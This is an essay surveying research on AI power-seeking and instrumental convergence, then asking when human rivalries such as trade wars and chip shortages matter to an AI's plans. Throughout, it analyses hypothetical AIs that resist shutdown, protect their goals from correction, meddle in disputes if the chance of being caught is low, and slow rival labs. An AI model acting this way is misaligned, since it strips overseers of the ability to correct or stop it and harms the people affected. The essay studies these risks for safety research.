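Retargetability tends to grow with competence. Turner and Tadepalli's main example is Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which rewards are so rare that DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, never got out of the first room. No choice of reward could have made it leave, so it wasn't retargetable in this respect. An algorithm that explores better can learn to reach far more outcomes outside the room than inside it, so most reward functions would lead it out. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that training methods become more useful as they become more retargetable, and that good enough methods will produce agents that seek power in the real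 world.

Whether most reward functions favour staying alive depends on whether they reward actions or eventual outcomes. Suppose a player has five actions and dies unless it chooses "down". If the rewards are for actions, most reward functions favour one of the other four, and the player dies. If the rewards are for eventual outcomes, most favour staying alive, because a living player can reach many more outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli find a system rewarded for its actions less worrying, but also less useful. They add that their results are no cause for concern if the AI is aligned with human interests, since people would want a useful robot to keep itself running.

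Training is supposed to favour good goals, so an AI's goals are not picked at random. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) tried to account for this in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* by starting with all the goals that fit what the agent did in training. In the video game CoinRun, for example, researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far end. Its behaviour fitted two goals, reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

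Krakovna and Kramar then imagine an agent in a situation it never met in training, where it can either shut down or carry on. Training has not determined how the agent values states it never visited, so swapping the rewards of those states contradicts nothing it did in training. If the agent can reach *n* states that it can keep returning to, and cares enough about the future, then at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the goals that fit its training lead it to avoid shutdown. With three such states, that is again at least three quarters.

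In this model the agent collects the reward for shutdown only once but can collect the others repeatedly. That favours carrying on, even if the agent doesn't weight future rewards very heavily. For the robot at the junction, any γ above 0.5 would be enough.

The proof assumes that the agent learns a goal at all, that rewards are never negative, and that the agent can't return from the new situation to any state it knew in training. It also assumes that training selects a goal at random from all those that fit. The result depends mostly on this last assumption, which is also the hardest to believe. An agent that learned not to knock people over in one building would probably avoid it in the next because the situations are similar, but the theorem doesn't include similarity between situations.

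*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives a reason to think training could do worse than pick goals at random. An AI with ambitious misaligned goals would expect its supervisors to penalise bad behaviour, so it would behave well during training and earn high rewards, which would reinforce the goals that led it to behave well. The argument applies only once an AI already has such goals and understands that people are watching it.

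### From useful to catastrophic

Suppose the theorems did apply to real AIs. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that this still wouldn't show that AI is likely to disempower humanity. He separates three claims that writers on the subject often run together:

1. Power would help agents with a wide range of goals to achieve them.
2. A wide range of agents would be likely to pursue power.
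3. They would be likely to pursue it to such a degree that, if they succeeded, humanity would lose power permanently and catastrophically.

In defining instrumental convergence, Bostrom infers that many agents are likely to pursue certain things because those things would help them achieve a wide range of goals. Thorstad replies that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Most people pursue some money, far fewer would commit a serious crime for it, and hardly anybody tries to rule the world.

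The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow similarly argues in *Instrumental Divergence* that something can be valuable to have without being rational to pursue. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, he says, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money and would probably fail anyway.

Thorstad's objection is strong against a general forecast about AI but weaker against the conditional claim about an AI whose goals leave people out. He leaves the bank alone because of things he values for their own sake, and an AI that gave people no weight would lack most of those reasons. But Gallow's point applies even to a completely indifferent AI, which would still have to consider what it would have to give up in a bid for power, how likely the bid was to fail, and what else it could do instead.

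Thorstad also doubts that AIs will be misaligned enough for the third claim to hold. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but not dangerous. The argument works only if an AI places far too little weight on human disempowerment, or values something else so highly that it outweighs almost any harm. He accepts that smaller failures happen. One simulated agent, rewarded for seeing fewer dry tomatoes, learned to put a bucket over its head. But he thinks language models understand people too well to make such mistakes on a catastrophic scale. When he gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, the sole aim of curing cancer as fast as possible, it rejected his suggestion of giving everybody tumours for research.

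That is weak evidence, because a model's answers about an imaginary case can differ from its behaviour when it has a task to finish. Thorstad had made a related complaint in his 2024 paper, arguing that the theorems describe agents wise enough to overpower humanity but too foolish to grasp the reasons against it. The orthogonality thesis suggests the reply that an AI might grasp those reasons and not be moved by them. Thorstad grants that someone could argue this, but says they would need to argue it rather than assume it.

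He also objects that Turner and colleagues' theorems are mainly about shutdown. If an AI were already trying to take over, its resistance to shutdown would help explain why people couldn't simply turn it off. But resistance to shutdown doesn't show that it would try to take over in the first place. An AI could keep its options open to save the whales, and getting rid of people might even reduce its options by leaving it fewer agents to deal with. The natural response is that an AI that wants to keep running has a reason to control whoever can switch it off. How far it would go depends on how likely those people are to switch it off and on whether there are easier ways to stop them, such as being useful.

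### Dreamland and relabelled rewards

Thorstad then argues that the same counting argument can favour a harmless outcome. Suppose designers replace the shutdown state with what he calls Dreamland, a network of harmless states in which the agent does things like counting sheep. The agent can move between any two of these states, but once it enters Dreamland it can never leave. If Dreamland has twelve states and the room still has three, the best of the fifteen is in Dreamland 80% of the time. By the reasoning that led the robot to avoid shutdown, it would now usually enter Dreamland and stay there for ever.

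Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders of the theorem with two bad choices. They can accept the result, in which case designers have an easy way to make AI safe. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would notice that twelve ways of counting sheep are much the same, and would treat Dreamland like a single shutdown state. He has some sympathy with this response, but it gives up counting states, which was the only reason to think the agent would avoid shutdown.

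A better reply replaces the count with an assumption that the AI's goals concern the world outside it. Most goals in this literature do, such as making paperclips or proving theorems. For a goal like that, it makes little difference whether the AI shuts down or counts sheep, since either way it stops affecting the world. An AI that stays active could get the same result by doing nothing, but it also has other options, so it can expect to do at least as well by its own standards as it would by shutting down, however one divides up the states.

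Tarsney (2025) uses this argument in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* to support the idea that survival is a convergent instrumental goal, but acknowledges that it involves some idealisation. For one thing, the argument ignores what an AI might have to give up to avoid shutdown. It would also fail for an AI that cared about shutdown itself, for example because its designers had taught it to accept being turned off.

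Wang (2025) observes in *Will power-seeking AGIs harm human society?* that arguments about power usually rest on the assumption that an AI's internal model of the world would resemble a human one. This is uncertain, and if the model were different, the AI might not seek any familiar kind of power. It might still seek a kind that nobody had thought to guard against. AIs that learn mostly from human writing may share enough of our concepts to make Wang's doubt less pressing, but relying on that for much more capable systems would be rash.

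Thorstad's other main objection is that we learn little about how an agent will behave by relabelling its rewards. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. He would rob her if those values were swapped, but he doesn't think they could easily have been. Now suppose he values helping, robbing, blackmailing and murdering her at 1, −100, −150 and −500. Of the 24 ways to rearrange those numbers, 18 favour a crime, the same three quarters as at the junction, but that doesn't mean Thorstad has a 75% chance of being a criminal. Reasonable training might likewise lead an AI to prefer shutdown to harming people.

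Turner and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They note that some relabelled reward functions may be more likely than others and that designers usually try to specify a good one. They reply that it may be hard to specify one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

Krakovna and Kramar's theorem is a better answer, because it relabels only states the agent never visited in training. Thorstad would probably object that he has firm views about blackmail even though he may never have had the chance to try it. Whether an AI's training would carry over to new situations in the same way is an empirical question that counting cannot settle.

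Tarsney adds that a 50% chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about. That is true, but the theorems don't establish a 50% chance either. They give the share of goals on a list that favour a certain choice, and somebody still has to show that the way real AIs get their goals makes this share a good estimate of the chance that they seek power.

### What random desires predict

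Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that an AI's desires are random. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and picks at random how much she values each way the world might turn out. Then he gives her a choice among *n* options and checks whether some options have a greater than 1 in *n* chance of being chosen.

He finds that Sia is biased towards options that leave less to chance, options that preserve her present desires, and options that give her more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, new technology or resources, although any of these might give her more choices in a particular case.

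A small calculation shows how random desires can produce a dislike of chance. Suppose Sia can have outcome A for certain, outcome B for certain, or a coin toss between C and D, and that her values for all four are random numbers between 0 and 1. The coin toss is worth the average of two random numbers, which tends to fall near the middle, so it is less often the best of the three options. She would choose it about 29% of the time and each of the certain outcomes about 35% of the time.

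The biases can conflict, because an option that leads to more choices later is often less predictable. In an online discussion of a draft, Gallow said he had no idea which bias would be stronger in a given decision.

Gallow's model treats Sia's value for one possible world as independent of her value for every other, so we could know that she loves a world with a million paperclips and still have no idea how she feels about a world with a million and one. Real goals have more structure. An agent that wanted as much as possible of almost any physical product would have a use for energy and materials, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares got their stronger results about resources by building this kind of structure into their model. Gallow's work therefore leaves open whether AIs would seek resources, but it shows that we can't conclude they would from ignorance about their goals alone. Supporters of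 the idea need to say what kinds of goals they have in mind.

His finding that Sia would tend to preserve her desires matters to anyone who hopes to correct an AI later. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Being rational about means involves taking suitable steps towards one's current goals. An agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, so it isn't failing to take a step its goals require. For example, a man who gives up wanting to learn the piano hasn't chosen a bad way of learning it.

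One reply in the online discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* is that developers will probably build AIs that judge the future by their present values, since people roughly do the same. Such an AI would expect a change of goals to lead to a worse future, so it would have a reason to prevent the change. Southan, Ward and Semler may be right that a rational agent need not judge the future this way, but if useful AIs tend to do so, they would still tend to have a reason to protect their goals.

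### Agents within reach of near-absolute power

Tarsney wanted a more general result than the earlier theorems, which rely on rewards that add up over time and on particular environments. He uses decision trees, in which choices and chance events lead to final outcomes. An agent has more power at one point in the tree than at another if it can bring about a wider range of probabilities over those outcomes. He assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and has some preferences, but that we don't know which outcomes it prefers.

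Suppose the agent can choose between two positions, one of which offers everything the other does and something more. Tarsney proves that an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose the position that offers more. If that position would let the agent do a little better whatever it wanted, the agent is practically certain to choose it, and would even accept a small risk of a bad outcome to get there. Extra money, energy or computing power might work roughly like this.

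Most real choices aren't so simple, because they make some things easier and others harder. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. An agent can either rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely, or choose one and make it three times as likely as each of the others. The table shows the expected utility of both options for two agents, one happy with nine outcomes and one happy with only one. A good outcome is worth 1 and a bad one 0.

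| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Make one outcome likelier |
|---|---|---|
| Happy with nine outcomes out of ten | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Happy with one outcome out of ten | 0.11 | 0.25 |

The agent that is easy to please wants protection from the one bad outcome, while the agent that is hard to please wants a better chance of the good outcome. Unless we know which kind is more common, we can't say which option an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose. Tarsney proves that every complete ranking of situations by power has this problem.

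It largely disappears if an agent can get absolute power, by which he means the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No situation could be better for an agent that maximises expected utility, whatever its goals, and nearly absolute power is almost as good. Instrumental convergence is therefore much more useful for predicting the behaviour of agents with a good chance of getting such power, unless they already expect to do very well or the attempt would require very large sacrifices. It may be relatively little help in predicting what AIs will do if they have to live among many other powerful agents, as people do now.

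Tarsney's result is most informative about the kind of AI that the claim about human rivalries concerns. The claim's third step describes an AI that could get power and resources without human cooperation and stop people from taking them back. Such an AI would have a good chance of near-absolute power, at least over the Earth, so most of the disputes about which options to count would matter little. A weaker AI might have to take a large risk for a modest gain in power, and the theorems don't show that it would take that risk.

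Tarsney doesn't argue that anyone will build an AI with such prospects, or that a real AI's goals would be anything like random. His proofs also assume that the AI maximises expected utility, and he is sceptical of the argument that sufficiently capable agents must do so. An AI might be averse to seeking power, and it would then sometimes turn power down even when it would serve its other goals.

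One agent's power doesn't always come at the expense of another's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that any of them could get any topping by suggesting it. In his sense, they all have absolute power over the pizza. Conflict begins when agents want different things and won't give way, as would presumably happen if an AI wanted to cover farmland with solar panels. Tarsney leaves it to others to work out formally when gaining power means taking it from someone else.

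### Modest and short-term goals

An AI that is already close to achieving its goal has less reason to gamble. Suppose that gaining absolute power would give an AI its best possible outcome, worth 1, and that a failed attempt would give it the worst, worth 0. The attempt is worthwhile only if the chance of success is greater than the value the AI expects without it. An AI that expects 0.1 would take a 20% chance. An AI that expects 0.95 would turn down a 90% chance but accept a 99% chance.

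Modest goals are therefore better protection against an AI that might fail than against one that almost certainly wouldn't. Some people argue that the drawbacks of acquiring power would be so small for a superintelligence that even a slight benefit would outweigh them. Gallow warns against taking this for granted, because a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so assuming the drawbacks would be small means assuming something about the AI's desires.

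A short deadline can protect people even from a very capable AI. In one of Gallow's examples, Sia wants only to bring somebody a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. She would be irrational to improve her own mind, develop new technology or hoard resources first, because the milk would arrive later. Similarly, if the robot at the junction cares only about its next step, it is as likely to prefer shutdown as the doorway. But this protection is hard to keep in an AI that has to run a factory or a research programme for months, because it can't do the job well without caring what happens months from now.

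## When a human rivalry is irrelevant to an AI's plans

An AI that wanted more chips would have a reason to follow a trade war only if the trade war affected what the AI could get or how it should try to get it. Researchers who study incentives and robot learning have developed tests for whether a fact matters to an agent's choices in this way. Their examples are mostly recommender systems, university admissions, robots and cars. The examples below apply the tests to rivalries between nations and companies, which goes beyond anything these researchers have argued and depends on guesses about how human events would affect an AI's results.

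### Drawing a decision

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) analyses decisions with causal influence diagrams, which are nodes joined by arrows. A decision node stands for the agent's choice, a utility node for what the agent is trying to maximise, and the other nodes for facts about the world. Most arrows run from a cause to its effect. An arrow from a fact into the decision node means the agent knows that fact when it chooses.

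People have long used influence diagrams to improve their decisions. Everitt and colleagues use them to predict what a machine learning system will do if it becomes good at pursuing its objective. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) also uses them, to study how people might get an AI to reveal what it knows.

Suppose an AI must put all its computing hardware in either country A or country B. The countries are in a dispute, and the loser will be cut off from imported chips and power equipment. The AI wants to do as much computing as possible and places no value on either country. The diagram has a decision node (the site), a world node (who loses the dispute) and a utility node (computing done). Arrows run from the first two nodes to the third, but none runs from the dispute to the site, because the AI must choose before it knows who will lose.

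### Knowing, responding and influencing

A fact has value of information if the agent could expect to do better by learning it before making its decision:

VoI(*X*) = best expected utility if the agent knows *X* − best expected utility if it doesn't

To test for this in a diagram, one adds an arrow from *X* to the decision and checks whether *X* could still provide information about the utility that the decision affects, given the agent's choice and everything else it observes. If it couldn't, *X* has no value of information, whatever the numbers. Everitt and colleagues prove that if it could, at least some numbers would give *X* a positive value of information. In the illustration, the dispute passes the test because it directly affects how much computing gets done.

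The test is whether information can travel along any path between *X* and the utility. If a dispute leads to an export ban and the ban leads to a shortage, an AI that already knows about the ban learns nothing more about the shortage from the dispute. Observing a common cause of two events also blocks the path between them, while observing a common effect opens one. A strike and an export ban may be unrelated, but once the AI knows there is a shortage, learning that there was no strike makes a ban more likely.

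*A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (Vassend, 2026) applies similar reasoning to how much something is worth. A risk factor for a bad reaction to an antibiotic matters to a doctor's assessment of the drug only if the doctor doesn't know whether the patient will react badly. Similarly, an AI that already knew which site would keep its supplies would not need the details of the dispute, at least for this decision.

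A fact has a response incentive if, under every optimal policy, changing the fact would change the decision in at least some circumstances. The test is to delete the arrows into the decision from observations that don't help the agent, then check whether a path of arrows still leads from the fact to the decision. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a university that predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. In their example, race affects which school an applicant attended, school affects grades, and gender doesn't affect grades. The predictor therefore has an incentive to respond to race, which it never sees, but not to gender, which it does see. Learning an applicant's race wouldn't improve the predictions, because the school already provides any information about grades that race could.

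An AI could respond to a trade war without knowing that there was one. If it saw only chip prices, and the trade war raised them, it would buy fewer chips or buy them elsewhere. Someone watching its purchases might think it knew about the trade war.

The remaining test is for an instrumental control incentive, which an agent has when it can affect its utility by influencing a fact. A diagram allows this if a path of arrows runs from the decision to the fact and on to the utility. The illustration has no such path through the dispute, because the choice of site doesn't affect who loses. There would be one if the AI could also lobby a government or leak a negotiator's emails.

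Everitt and colleagues describe a system that recommends posts to get as many clicks as possible. The posts affect users' opinions, which affect what users click on, so the system has an incentive to influence those opinions. For instance, it might show posts that stir up strong emotions if emotional users are easier to predict. Its objective doesn't include opinions, so it is indifferent to them in the same sense that an AI might be indifferent to who wins a trade war. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts from users' original preferences, so that changing users' opinions wouldn't increase its reward.

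An agent can want to control something without being able to. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois et al., 2020) describes a lecturer who wants her students to do well in a test and is deciding whether to put a lecture online. She would stop the students from falling ill if she could, but she can't, so she has no control incentive over illness. She can't foresee illness either, so it doesn't affect her decision. She does have a control incentive over attendance, because she can affect it.

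Illness isn't strictly irrelevant to the lecturer, because she would gain from preventing it if she could. Similarly, a human rivalry doesn't have to be strictly irrelevant to an AI to make no difference to what it does. An AI might ignore a war that it could neither predict nor influence, even if the war was bad for it. If it became more capable, it might start to intervene in human contests because it now could, even though its goals hadn't changed.

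Training can also limit what an AI has an incentive to control. *MONA* (2025) describes a way to train an agent to consider only its immediate reward and an overseer's approval of its current action. The paper uses the test from *Agent Incentives* to show that an ordinary reinforcement learning agent can have a control incentive over every later state, while an agent trained this way has none beyond the current step. Such an agent would have no incentive of its own to influence next year's election, though it might still take actions that affected the election if its overseer approved of them.

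An AI can also change a contest without any incentive to do so. If it put the world's largest data centre in country A because the electricity there was cheap, it might shift the balance of power towards A by accident. The test for a control incentive is designed to exclude side effects like this.

These tests show only whether an incentive is possible. Everitt and colleagues warn that they don't help to compare the strength of different incentives. An arrow from the dispute to the AI's computing looks the same whether losing access to imports would shut a site down or slow it by a thousandth. The tests also require knowing what causes what, which is hard for a recommender system and much harder for relations between governments. They cover only a single decision by an agent that chooses well. Carey and colleagues accept that incentives predict behaviour only imperfectly, even for an agent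 smart enough to do what helps it reach its goals.

### Four kinds of fact

In *Denoised MDPs*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2022) tried to make robots learn faster by having them ignore whatever doesn't matter to their task. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the model behind the theorems on power.) They sort facts by whether the agent can control them and whether they affect its reward. In their example, a person opens the curtains to let in sunlight, and the movement frightens a bird outside while a plane crosses the sky.

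- The curtain is controllable and affects the reward.
- The bird is controllable, since opening the curtain scares it away, but doesn't affect the reward.
- The weather affects the reward but isn't controllable.
- The plane is neither controllable nor relevant to the reward.

Wang and colleagues argue that only the curtain matters to the person's choice. The weather, for example, is irrelevant because opening the curtain is the best plan however sunny it is.

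Human contests don't belong permanently to any of these groups. The table gives invented examples for an AI that needs chips.

| Contest | Circumstances | Can the AI affect it? | Does it affect the AI's results? | Can the AI ignore it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade war | It will raise the price of chips from one of two suppliers | No | Yes | No, because it affects which supplier is better |
| Trade war | It will delay the AI by a week whatever the AI does | No | Yes | Yes |
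| Election | Both candidates have the same policy on chips | No | No | Yes |
| Election | One candidate would ban chip exports, and the AI could sway voters | Yes | Yes | No |
| Price war | Two chip makers are undercutting each other, and the AI is a small customer | No | Yes | No, because it affects when and where to buy |
| Price war | Two cafés compete for the custom of builders at the AI's new data centre | Yes | No | Yes |

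The two trade wars are equally far beyond the AI's control, and both make it worse off, but it can ignore only the one that costs it the same whatever it does. Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen (2018), in *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, proved a general version of this. Suppose some part of the world evolves without being affected by the agent, and the agent's reward is the sum of two terms:

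reward = (a term that depends only on that part of the world) + (a term that can also depend on the agent's situation and actions)

The outside term has the same expected total under every plan, so it can't change which plan is best. The agent can drop it and still find an optimal plan.

The theorem lets an agent ignore a reward, but not necessarily the facts that determine it. In Dietterich and colleagues' proof, the part of the world the agent can't affect can still influence the agent's own situation and the other reward term. For example, a trade war could cost an AI a fixed sum and also determine which factories would sell to it. The AI could leave the fixed sum out of its calculations, but it would still have to track which factories would sell to it.

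Wang and colleagues therefore add a stricter condition. To count as noise, an uncontrollable fact that affects the reward must evolve on its own, have no influence on anything the agent controls, and only add to or subtract from the reward. They acknowledge that a sailor shouldn't ignore the wind, though nobody can control it. Even the weather in their own example is noise only because opening the curtain takes no effort. If getting out of bed were a nuisance, the person might get up only on sunny days.

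### Facts beyond an AI's control

*Learning World Models with Identifiable Factorization* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2023) rejects the conclusion that only controllable facts matter, arguing that an agent should consider everything that affects its reward, directly or indirectly. For example, a driver can't control the weather or directly control other cars, but has to take account of both. The paper's method, IFactor, sorts facts into the same four groups but allows facts in different groups to affect one another.

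They tested this on a simulated robot that has to press a button to turn a television screen green, despite flickering lights, a shaky camera and a video playing on the screen. The robot's policy did best when trained on every fact that IFactor had classed as relevant to the reward. It did worse when trained on only the controllable facts among them, or when also given irrelevant facts. But overall, IFactor did only about as well on this task as Wang and colleagues' method, which plans with only the facts it treats as controllable.

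Part of the disagreement is about what counts as controllable. Liu and colleagues call something controllable only if an action affects it directly, in a single step. In one of their tests, an agent pushes a cart with a pole balanced on top, and their method, IFactor, classes the cart's position as controllable but the pole's angle as uncontrollable, because the push affects the pole one step later. Wang and colleagues group the things an agent controls with anything that influences them, so their method should keep information about the wind when the wind affects a boat the agent is steering. The two papers largely agree that an agent has to keep track of outside facts that change how well its actions work.

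An AI would rarely affect a human rivalry in a single step. Governments, for example, respond to a large purchase of chips over months. A rivalry that seems beyond the AI's influence from one day to the next could still change because of the AI's actions over a year.

Later researchers still disagree about how much a robot can safely leave out. *Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models* (2024) criticises Wang and colleagues' method because it tends to overlook facts that are unrelated to control but might affect the reward. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026) divides uncontrollable facts into those that influence what the agent controls, which the paper calls control-relevant, and those that don't.

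In *CF-JEPA*, Byrd, Wright and Ha (2026) built a system that plans using only the part of a scene that its actions affect. They tested it on a task with a simulated arm, adding coloured rectangles at the edges of the image as distractions. It succeeded 48% of the time, compared with 10% and 7% for two systems that planned with everything they saw. Without the rectangles, it did worse than both, succeeding 61% of the time while one of them reached 66% and the other 86%. Byrd and colleagues say their approach works for background clutter but couldn't deal with something that interfered with the task, such as an object blocking the view. A trade war that stopped chip deliveries would be that kind of interference.

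In *CausalDreamer*, Jha, Lukas and colleagues (2026) did the opposite, training their system to predict rewards from both controllable and uncontrollable facts. On a scale where random actions score 0 and an expert scores 1, the system's average score rose from 0.175 to 0.199 on familiar tasks and from 0.246 to 0.307 on altered versions of them. This only weakly supports Liu and colleagues, because the part of the system that rates possible plans can also use facts the system has classed as irrelevant.

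Facts that an agent can't influence may even be the main thing it needs to learn. *Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics* (Maran, Salaorni and Restelli, 2026) considers agents that already know how their own actions work. In one example, a taxi drives on a small grid where traffic sometimes blocks three of the squares. The taxi has no effect on the traffic but has to route around it. An algorithm that was given the rules for how the taxi moves and had to learn only about the traffic found the best policy within the first few trips, while a standard algorithm that had to learn both needed thousands.

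Maran and colleagues prove that any algorithm must incur some loss while it learns about the part of the world it can't control, and that this minimum loss grows with the number of states that part can be in. But the agent can learn by watching, without experimenting, because the traffic is the same whatever the taxi does. *Hindsight Learning for MDPs with Exogenous Inputs* (2022) makes similar assumptions for resource management problems, where the agent knows how its own system works and the only unknown is what comes in from outside.

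An AI that understood its own data centres very well might be in much the same position. Its remaining uncertainty could be mostly about fuel prices, export rules and wars, and it could learn about them by reading the news, without doing anything people would notice. The comparison fails once the AI is large enough to affect those things itself. Maran and colleagues assume that a small investor's trades don't move the share price, which would be a poor assumption for an AI that bought a tenth of the world's chips.

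Theory also gives some reason to expect capable AIs to understand the contests that affect them. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent which performs well under a large enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate model of what causes what in it. If a dispute between two countries could change an AI's results, an AI that coped well with such changes would probably have learned something about how the dispute worked. However, *General agents contain world models* (2025) finds that an agent can handle many different tasks without knowing how things that happen at the same time affect one another.

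### How much a dispute matters

The diagrams leave out how much the AI would gain from knowing which country will lose the dispute. In the illustration, suppose that each country is equally likely to lose, and that a site produces 10 units of computing if it keeps its supplies and none if it loses them. Without knowing who will lose, the AI would get 5 units on average wherever it builds. If it knew, it would build in the other country and get 10, so the information is worth 5 units, or half the maximum output.

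Suppose that being cut off would reduce a site's output by only 1%. The AI can expect 9.95 units without knowing who will lose and 10 if it knows, so the information is worth only 0.05 units. If the AI made its own chips and power equipment, both sites would produce 10 whatever happened, and the information would be worth nothing. The table includes other variations.

| Situation | Expected output without knowing | Expected output with knowledge | Value of knowing |
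|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off stops all output | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| The same, but A has a 90% chance of losing | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| The same as the first row, but the AI can move afterwards at a cost of 1 | 9.5 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Cut-off costs 1% of output | 9.95 | 10 | 0.05 |
| The AI has its own supplies | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Cut-off stops all output, but the AI has already built in A and can't move | 5 | 5 | 0 |

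For an AI that can't move later, the value of knowing which country will lose equals the output lost in a cut-off multiplied by the chance that the AI would otherwise have picked the wrong country. A dispute with enormous consequences can therefore be hardly worth investigating if the loser is already obvious. Imperfect forecasts can still be useful. In the original case, one that was right 80% of the time would raise the expected output from 5 to 8.

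Knowing the result in advance is worth the same to the AI in the last two rows, but its incentives are very different. An AI with its own supplies is no better off if one side wins than if the other does. An AI that is stuck in A can't use advance news of the result, but it would gain 5 units on average by making sure that A won. It therefore has a strong reason to influence the dispute, even though it is indifferent to the people of both A and B.

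Influencing a rivalry usually carries more risk than watching it. Suppose the stranded AI could raise A's chance of winning from 50% to 60%, but people would switch it off if they caught it, leaving it to produce nothing. Meddling would raise its expected output from 5 to 6 if nobody caught it, so it would be worth trying if the chance of getting caught was below about 17%. If a cut-off reduced output by only 1%, success would raise the expected output from 9.95 to 9.96, and meddling would be worth trying only if the chance of getting caught was below about 0.1%.

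Irrelevance is therefore a matter of degree. Spare parts in storage, a second site or the ability to move quickly would all make the dispute matter less. The effort needed to follow the dispute matters too. A person wouldn't spend a year studying trade law to gain 0.05 units of computing, but a capable AI might be able to follow every trade negotiation in the world using less computing than that. As AIs become more capable, they may have less to gain from knowing about human rivalries but also need much less effort to follow them.

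An AI with its own supplies would not depend on the outcome of this dispute, but other rivalries could still affect it. For example, if two companies were racing to build a system powerful enough to compete with it, the AI would have a strong reason to find out which company was ahead and slow that company down.

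## How human rivalry helps or threatens an AI that still depends on people

No AI in 2026 has supplies of its own. In January, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI testing group METR, described a self-sufficient population of AIs as one that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if everybody on Earth died. Its robots would repair the power grid, mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and etch those into chips. The AIs would have to find a substitute whenever a fuel or raw material ran short. This test is stricter than independence, because an AI could be independent without growing.

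In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee guess that today's AIs need tens of millions of people to keep them running. Neither had a detailed count, and Cotra would like somebody to make one.

### What people supply

Chips are probably the hardest thing to replace. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips, according to the research group Epoch AI. A finished AI chip also needs stacks of fast memory and a packaging process that joins the parts. In 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used more than 90% of the world's supply of both, but only about 12% of its advanced processor output, so memory and packaging probably limited AI chip production.

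Manufacturing capacity also ran short in 2026. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis estimates that AI takes just under 60% of the output of one of TSMC's leading processes and will take 86% in 2027 (The Decoder, *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines*). The firm doesn't expect TSMC to catch up with demand for at least two years. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, admitted in June that customers wanted more than the company could supply (Wang, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*, 2026).

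Commercial rivalry could help an AI that wanted more hardware, even if the AI did nothing, though some of the extra chips would go to competing AIs. AI companies are bidding for the same chips, and weak phone sales are freeing factory capacity to make them. SemiAnalysis calculates that giving AI chips a quarter of the phone makers' share of this manufacturing capacity would allow about 700,000 more of Nvidia's Rubin chips to be made.

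A data centre also needs a constant supply of electricity, which a war can cut off. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. Amazon reported structural damage and interrupted power, according to Fortune (2026). Two of the three zones in Amazon's Emirati region went offline. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* cites the Uptime Institute's view that the strikes were the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of that size. An AI that ran only in those two zones would have stopped, and although a copy elsewhere would have saved its software, the computing capacity would still have been lost.

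Repairs depend on knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee points out that thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings prevent a particular fault in a particular machine. If everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but the machines and textbooks remained, he thinks the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories. Cotra expects companies to train AIs to do this work because automating it would be profitable. Until then, a war or a travel ban could separate an AI from the engineers it needs. But countries competing to make their own chips have a reason to spread the engineers' knowledge.

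An AI also needs permission to operate. A company that is falling behind its rivals has a reason to give its AI more freedom, because checking everything the AI does takes time. But a rival might sabotage the AI, and a frightened government might order the company to shut it down.

An AI would therefore tend to benefit most from a rivalry that stops short of war. Suppose a race would double an AI's hardware if peace held, while a war would destroy all of it. An AI that wanted as much hardware as possible on average would prefer the race to no race if the chance of war was below 50%. If it expected to become independent in a few years anyway, it would have more to lose from a war, and even a small chance of one might make it prefer no race.

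### Divided groups facing a common threat

Rivalry could also help an AI by stopping people from acting together against it. Park and Tegmark (2023), in *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*, modelled how division affects a movement facing a common threat. They wanted to explain why people who had already lost work to AI, such as illustrators, got so little support from people who might lose work later. The opponent in their model is a movement to deploy AI without limits on replacing workers. Applying the model to rival nations facing a hostile AI extends it beyond its original purpose.

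The threatened movement has *m* parts and its opponent has *n*. Each side divides its strength equally among its parts, and the two sides fight one battle after another. If the opponent has *s* times the movement's total strength, the movement wins each battle with probability

*p* = 1 / (1 + *sm*/*n*)

The movement wins the conflict if it gets *n* battles ahead, and the opponent wins if it gets *m* ahead. The movement's overall chance is

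*q* = [1 − (*sm*/*n*)ᵐ] / [1 − (*sm*/*n*)ᵐ⁺ⁿ]

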